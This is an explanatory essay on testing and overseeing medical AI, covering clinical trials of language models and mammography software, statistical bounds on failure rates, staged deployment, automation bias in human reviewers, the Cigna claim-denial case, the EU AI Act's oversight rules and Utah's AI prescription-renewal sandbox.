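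Expert ratings are a better test of the machine's work than simple agreement, because an expert can prefer the machine's answer to a colleague's. But ratings can also mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic examined the same patients independently and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95%.

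The clinic's physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The rate was about 1 percentage point lower after the model's comments, a difference that could easily have been chance. Laboratory tests did not show much benefit either. The health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and did not detect significantly more illness.

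Academic physicians read only the notes of 59 selected patients, and by their ratings the comments cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The clinic's physicians saw a drop of only 4 points for the same patients. The model may have improved the notes more than the care. Alternatively, the academics may have recognised long-term benefits that the clinic's physicians missed, since they had more training and most of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right because, for ethical reasons, nobody was treated according to either of the health workers' plans.

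### How many clean cases are enough

A machine may have made no serious error only because it has not handled enough cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 with logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

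| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Serious errors in 100,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A record of 250 clean cases is compatible with 12 harmed patients in every 1,000, more than twice the 5 whom the doctors harmed in the manager's example. She would need 600 clean cases to conclude that the machine was better than the doctors. Even a machine that harms only 1 patient in 1,000 would fail that test about 45% of the time, because the test allows no failures. The bound can still be calculated after one failure, but it rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

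In the Boston study, for example, a physician watched every conversation with AMIE and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. None of the 100 conversations needed stopping, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That figure covers only dangers a physician would notice while watching.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and the probability of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Real cases often meet neither condition.

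Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. When Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, planned a trial in Kenya with about 90 patients per clinician, they assumed that this similarity meant they would need 1.5 times as many patients as if all had been independent. By the standard formula, a correlation of less than 0.006 between patients of the same clinician is enough to cause this increase. At the same ratio, the 30,000 cases in the table become 45,000. The problem can be much worse with software. If a program renews the same drug 250 times and the drug's entry in its database is correct, the tester has learned very little about the other entries.

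The test cases may also differ from those the machine will be used on. Developers can easily collect clear scans from a university hospital, but the machine may work less well on scans from an older scanner elsewhere. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports this problem in breast screening. The British researchers had a related problem when they connected Google's system to 12 working sites. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged a mammogram as suspicious.

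Software updates are harder to deal with because the new version is usually better on average but can still be worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Of 200 cancers that the radiologists had not found, the old version gave the highest score to 90 and the new one to 89, with 23 cancers gaining that score and 24 losing it.

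Strictly, then, a hospital should start counting again after every update. Some engineers think this wastes evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over confidence from before a change if the change can be assumed to be an improvement. Larsen and colleagues' results give reason for caution about that assumption. The earlier evidence may also count for little. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a new setting, and 1,000 failure-free cases in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

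### Releasing the machine in stages

Few hospitals can test 30,000 cases before they start, and even a very good test can be wrong. Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability, gave an example at a workshop. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but certifiers have badly misjudged the other 10%, which crash once in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. A period of safe operation reduces that chance, while more testing of the same kind may not.

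Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used similar reasoning to explain how aviation can certify software at all. An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more, while test flights before certification may number about 1,000. The test flights cannot show that the software will last a lifetime. But the certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and safe flights in those months then support confidence in a larger fleet over the next six. In their formula, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is

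*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *q* is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault and *p* is its failure rate per flight if it has one. If *q* is 90% and *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 500 safe flights is about 96%. After 3,000 safe flights, the probability that the software is faulty has fallen from 10% to about 0.5%.

A learned system that reads scans will get some of them wrong, so a hospital cannot claim a 90% chance that the system has no faults. It can still limit patients' exposure by expanding use in stages. After *r* cases without a serious error, the failure rate is probably below 3/*r*, so the next *m* cases should bring fewer than 3*m*/*r* serious errors on average. If each stage is as large as all the earlier ones together, this limit is always 3, however many cases the system has already read. A hospital that will accept a limit of only one serious error per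 stage can increase the total by a third each time, and would need about 16 stages to get from 300 cases to 30,000, instead of 7 with doubling. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops a more rigorous method with the same aim.

The hospital can learn faster if it counts both injuries and near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends counting near misses for self-driving cars, because they are usually much more common than crashes and engineers can correct their causes before anyone dies.

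Staged release works badly when harm appears late. If each stage lasts a month and a missed cancer takes two years to become apparent, a hospital could complete 24 stages before it learned the results of the first. It could cap the number of patients until the first group's results are in, but wider use would then have to wait those two years. The machine may also have changed by then. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, but a newer version of the software had been available to clinics since December 2024.

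### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial is probably the best evidence so far for letting a machine take over part of a medical decision. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Transpara scored each mammogram in the second group, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. It decided whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram, but left the radiologists to judge whether the woman was healthy.

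The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next screening and are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the machine and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, below the researchers' preset limit of 1.20, so they could conclude that the new method was non-inferior. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the machine and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

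ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the result as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. The difference was only 82 cancers against 93, which could be chance, and the confidence interval leaves room for an increase of about 32 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The firmer conclusion is that radiologists can do much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

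The benefit of the extra detection is less clear. Radiologists with the machine found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the other group, yet only 11 fewer women had interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets finding them as a benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but confirming it will require results from later screening rounds and, ideally, data on deaths.

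MASAI provides no direct evidence about unsupervised use, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the study did not support replacing professionals. The Norwegian data give some idea of what might happen without radiologists. The older version of Transpara rated 80,136 examinations as low-risk, and 99.9% of these women had no cancer diagnosed at screening or before the next one. But radiologists found cancer at screening in 32 of the women rated low-risk. If the machine had cleared the low-risk examinations alone, it would have missed these cancers, about 4% of all those found at screening. The newer version would have missed 10.

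A Spanish trial came closer to testing this arrangement. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy in which the machine declared low-risk examinations normal with no radiologist, while two radiologists also read all 31,301 women's images in the standard way. The machine's strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that it also recalled 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 4.8%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found. The strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. The results are encouraging for unsupervised clearing of low-risk images, but these women were still protected by the standard reading, and the detection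 rates exclude cancers that both strategies missed.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Evidence for language models is weaker, although they can advise on a much wider range of problems. Agweyu and colleagues conducted a trial in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas do much of the work of doctors. They randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and left 51 without it. The tool read the officers' notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officers could ignore.

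An earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda had seemed promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, and independent physicians rated the quality of care from a sample of the records. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, diagnostic errors were 16% lower with the tool and treatment errors 13% lower. But patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

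The randomised trial had a similar result. A panel of physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

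Agweyu and colleagues described the tool as safe in their summary. Their discussion is rightly more careful, because the trial was too small to detect differences in rare serious harm. There were only 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, none of which the reviewers attributed to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest differences in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to notice a missed cancer or the effects of untreated high blood pressure.

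The trial provides even less evidence about what would happen if the model prescribed by itself. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An officer could reject such advice, whereas an autonomous system would have acted on it. But the officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Without the officers, some unsafe advice might have been carried out, but so might more of the good advice. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would have to compare the model alone with the officers.

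## Choosing the human role and checking that review works

Once a machine has passed its tests, the deployer has to decide what its staff will still do. Having a person check every decision is sometimes the safest choice. But a reviewer can also overrule a machine that was right, and in several experiments reviewers accepted most of the wrong answers the machine gave them.

### Four roles for people

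Suppose a hospital's machine decides 10,000 cases a month and a doctor needs three minutes to check each one carefully. Approving every case would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three doctors, and every patient would have to wait for a doctor's approval. The doctors would have a chance to stop any error before it reached a patient. That is worth the time and delay for decisions that nobody can undo, such as removing an organ, but human approval is too slow to stop a cyberattack that spreads through a network in seconds.

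A supervisor who steps in only to stop the machine doesn't delay its decisions and can watch many of them. This works only if she notices the problem in time and stopping is safe. An airline pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to react, but a driver may have a second or two. In the fatal 2018 self-driving crash in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver had looked away from the road.

With escalation, people review only the cases that the machine passes to them. If it passes one case in ten, the hospital needs 50 hours of review instead of 500, and most patients don't wait. But escalation depends on the machine identifying its own doubtful cases, so no one reviews the errors it makes with high confidence.

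Sampling takes the least time, at 10 hours to check one case in 50, but it protects few patients because nobody checks the other 98%. It is mainly useful for detecting that the machine has become worse, perhaps after an update. Even so, a sample of 200 cases has only about an 18% chance of including a fault that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Role | Staff time for 10,000 cases | Delay | Errors that people can stop |
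|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 500 hours | Every case waits | Any error, before it takes effect |
| Supervision with power to stop | Depends on how long the machine runs | None | Those the supervisor notices in time |
| Review of escalated cases (1 in 10) | 50 hours | Escalated cases wait | Those among the escalated cases |
| Sampling (1 in 50) | 10 hours | None | Very few, but a general decline may show |

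A hospital can also combine these roles. For large numbers of reversible decisions, the best default is probably to have people review the cases the machine escalates and a random sample of the rest, because the sample can uncover errors that the machine failed to escalate.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the machine gets 200 of the 10,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who checks them all corrects 60% of the errors, or 120, but also changes 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 98, to wrong ones. That leaves 80 old errors and 98 new ones, for a total of 178, a small improvement for 500 hours of work. A reviewer who corrects only 40% of the errors leaves 120 old errors and 98 new ones, for a total of 218, which is worse for patients than the machine's original 200.

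Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions must correct more than 49% of the errors.

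As the machine improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces. If the machine made only 50 errors in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who corrected all of them but spoiled 1% of the correct decisions would add about 100 new errors, doubling the total. A hospital that keeps the same review while its machine improves may eventually be paying for review that increases the number of errors.

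The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. When the harms differ, the hospital should multiply each side of the condition by the harm that kind of error causes. If each of the machine's errors injures a patient and each spoiled decision only leads to an unnecessary blood test, even the weaker reviewer is worth having.

Escalation can substantially reduce errors. Suppose the machine passes 1,000 cases to the weaker reviewer, including 150 of its 200 errors. She corrects 60 errors and wrongly changes 8 or 9 of the 850 correct decisions. About 149 errors remain, compared with 218 if she reviewed every case, and she does a tenth of the work. Escalated cases are probably harder, so she may do worse on them. But even if she wrongly changed 5% of the correct decisions instead of 1%, just over 180 errors would remain.

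### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented reason. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

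Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without errors, so the drop on the faulty cases was presumably much larger. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial had no group without recommendations, so we can't tell from it whether faulty advice is worse than none. The faulty set was also wrong in half the cases, which is hopefully more often than real advice would be.

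Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists went from 82.3% to 45.5%, which in the terms of the calculation means that even they caught fewer than half of the errors.

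Reviewers also defer more when an answer is difficult to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem because difficult cases are often the reason for having a reviewer. Having the machine explain its answers does not reliably solve it, since explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Lack of time makes all this worse. If the hospital allows 30 seconds for a check that needs three minutes, the doctor can do little except look for something obviously odd. She also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. Suppose the machine summarises a patient's record, leaves out an allergy and recommends penicillin. A doctor who reads only the summary will find the recommendation reasonable. She could catch the error by opening the record, or by making her own decision before she sees the machine's, but both take much of the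 time the machine was supposed to save.

Other reviewers trust the machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. It also cites a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but apparently made little use of them. The Kenyan clinical officers who ignored most of their tool's red warnings behaved similarly.

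### Losing practice

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, usually after something has gone wrong, without the routine work that once kept her in practice. The rest of the time she has to watch a machine that almost never fails, although people cannot monitor an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

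If a doctor sees only the tenth of cases that a machine escalates as difficult, she never sees the easy ones and may gradually lose her sense of what a normal case looks like.

Evidence of such a loss in medicine is recent and mixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software to point out polyps during colonoscopies. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648.

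The 19 doctors may have searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when such software was on. The 19 seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

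The drop may also have another cause. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after. Zhou points out that the two groups differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but once it was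 gone, their adjusted detection rate was no better than at the start. A Japanese study of 4,712 patients, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in unaided detection over three years.

It is reasonable to worry that doctors who use the machine for colonoscopy will lose skill, but researchers have not established that this happens. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that the effect needs confirmation and that there is no established remedy. A hospital can still take a simple precaution by switching the machine off for some cases and measuring how well its doctors do alone.

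### Where people improved the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. On average, people working with a machine did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine.

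When people outperformed the machine, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the machine outperformed people, the combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so these experiments are similar to having a reviewer who can override the machine.

In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the machine 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a hospital should choose reviewers who are at least as good as the machine on the cases they review, which is another argument for escalation.

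Most of those machines were older than today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better (by 0.53) than people alone, and worse (by 0.35) than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Only 171 results included the AI alone, and AI agents did most of the screening and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Still, the pattern was the same in a set of studies that barely overlaps with the earlier one. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that dividing the task may not be the cause.

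These averages mostly measure ordinary accuracy. A hospital may want a reviewer because she could stop a rare disaster, and the averages provide little information about her value in doing that.

Better design can also help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, marked with a red, yellow or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors got something close to a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. This would fit the idea that reviewers need independent information.

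Doctors in real clinics do not always copy the machine either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors were thinking for themselves, but it is not evidence that they would have caught a serious error.

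### Review in name only: the Cigna case

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. American insurers generally must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx program checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that the company accepted for the procedure. Cigna's doctors could then reject the mismatches in batches without opening a patient's file.

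Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit", with 50 rejections in ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

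No one can catch an error in a medical file in 1.2 seconds, or without opening it. The doctors' signatures therefore made PxDx's decisions look like professional judgements while adding almost nothing to them. PxDx was a simple matching program, but a much better one would have had the same problem.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, relying on a state requirement that reviews be "thorough, fair, and objective", according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that the health plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm. The judge disagreed because the plans required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary, as Mondaq's *Federal court refuses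 to dismiss challenge to plan administrators use* explains. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them.

That ruling did not settle whether Cigna broke the law. In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

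Since January 2025, California law has also allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's name, so a rule like this needs active enforcement.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to make human oversight more than nominal. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results correctly and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to reject a result, replace it with their own decision or switch the system off. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

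Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that this requirement is about ability, so a person's presence alone doesn't satisfy it. Regulators can easily check that a bank appointed and trained a reviewer, but will find it much harder to check whether she would notice a wrong refusal. Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a compliance firm, but the Cigna case supports his point.

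No deployer has to comply with these articles yet. The obligations for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit and hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU Council gave the delay its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the change took effect on 27 July.

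One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time.

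Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection to such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, and then lets the agency and the developer blame the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

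The experiments support much of this, but there are good reasons to keep a duty of oversight. Somebody has to be able to listen to a loan applicant whose income fell last year because she was on parental leave, and to change the decision. People can also stop a machine that starts refusing every applicant after a faulty update. Noticing such an obvious failure takes much less skill than finding one subtle error among 50 correct decisions. Green's review happens before adoption, so it could not catch a fault introduced by a later update.

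A regulator could combine the two positions by keeping Article 14 and asking each deployer for measurements showing that its reviewers catch errors. Without such measurements, Green's criticism seems right, and the deployer should not be allowed to count review as a safeguard.

### Signs that review is working

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant test cases. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether the security officer reacts. A hospital can mix wrong recommendations for invented patients in with the real ones. With 100 planted errors, it can estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points, which is just enough to tell 60% from 40%. The planted errors should resemble real ones and be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something.

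The hospital also needs to know how often reviewers change a correct machine decision to a wrong one. If this happens in about 1% of cases, a sample of 100 is far too small, and even 1,000 cases would contain only about ten examples. Independent experts would have to judge the cases without knowing which decision came from the machine.

Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead, because they don't show whether the overrides were right. In the earlier example, the reviewer who reduced errors overrode the machine in 2.2% of cases, and the one who increased them did so in 1.8%. About 55% of the first reviewer's overrides were right, compared with about 45% of the second's. If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces them only when more than half of the overrides are right.

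An override rate near zero could mean that the machine is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking, and planting errors in the machine's output can show which. A sudden rise in the rate after an update suggests that the machine has become worse, while a slow fall with no change to the machine suggests that reviewers are becoming less attentive. Reviewers may also be reluctant to override for other reasons, such as worry about how jurors would see a doctor who did.

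Time per case is the easiest sign to monitor because most software already records it. A long review isn't necessarily a careful one, so review time is most useful as a minimum. The hospital can time a few careful reviews, including opening the patient's record, and investigate when many approvals take much less time. It should look at individual reviewers and hours of the day as well as the average, since a doctor may check carefully in the morning and approve everything in the last hour of her shift.

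## Delegating health decisions: prescription renewals in Utah

In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without requiring a doctor to review the images. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's retinas, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In the supporting trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The researchers had set minimum results of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

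Utah is preparing to let a chatbot decide whether a patient stays on a drug. This goes further than IDx-DR, which decides who should see a specialist but doesn't treat anyone. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot by July 2026 and had indicated that it would mostly leave the field alone. The agency is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, while the states oversee doctors. Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, regards its system as practising medicine, which would put it under state oversight. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

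### What the state agreed to

Doctronic runs a free chatbot for health questions and sells video visits with doctors for $39. It applied to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a new technology under supervision (a regulatory sandbox). The company, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce made the project public on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

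The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows Doctronic's AI to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. All three parties signed the agreement, though its heading still includes the word "draft". The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

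The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and many are contraceptives. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. But the original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

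### From request to pharmacy

A patient proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label, and the software checks that the name on it is hers. If it cannot match the name or read the prescription, it rejects the request. Otherwise, it searches Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

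If the records agree, the chatbot asks the patient why she takes the drug and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then recommends a renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate any case that falls outside clinical guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI produced the renewal, can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

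These rules can produce sensible refusals. A reporter testing the system for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, and the system refused and transferred her to a doctor by video. She had recently refilled the prescription and did not need more.

### The three phases

Under part 3C of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, doctors do less checking as the number of patients grows.

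| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

This is a staged release, but part 3C has no pass mark. It lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how many renewals reach the pharmacy, but sets no minimum rate of agreement. The researchers who tested IDx-DR had to commit to such figures before they saw any results.

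The number of patients is also small. By the 3/*n* rule, even if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the system could still cause serious harm in up to 1.2% of cases. Those renewals might also cover only a few of the 192 drugs. The state has partly dealt with the problem of drug coverage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval.

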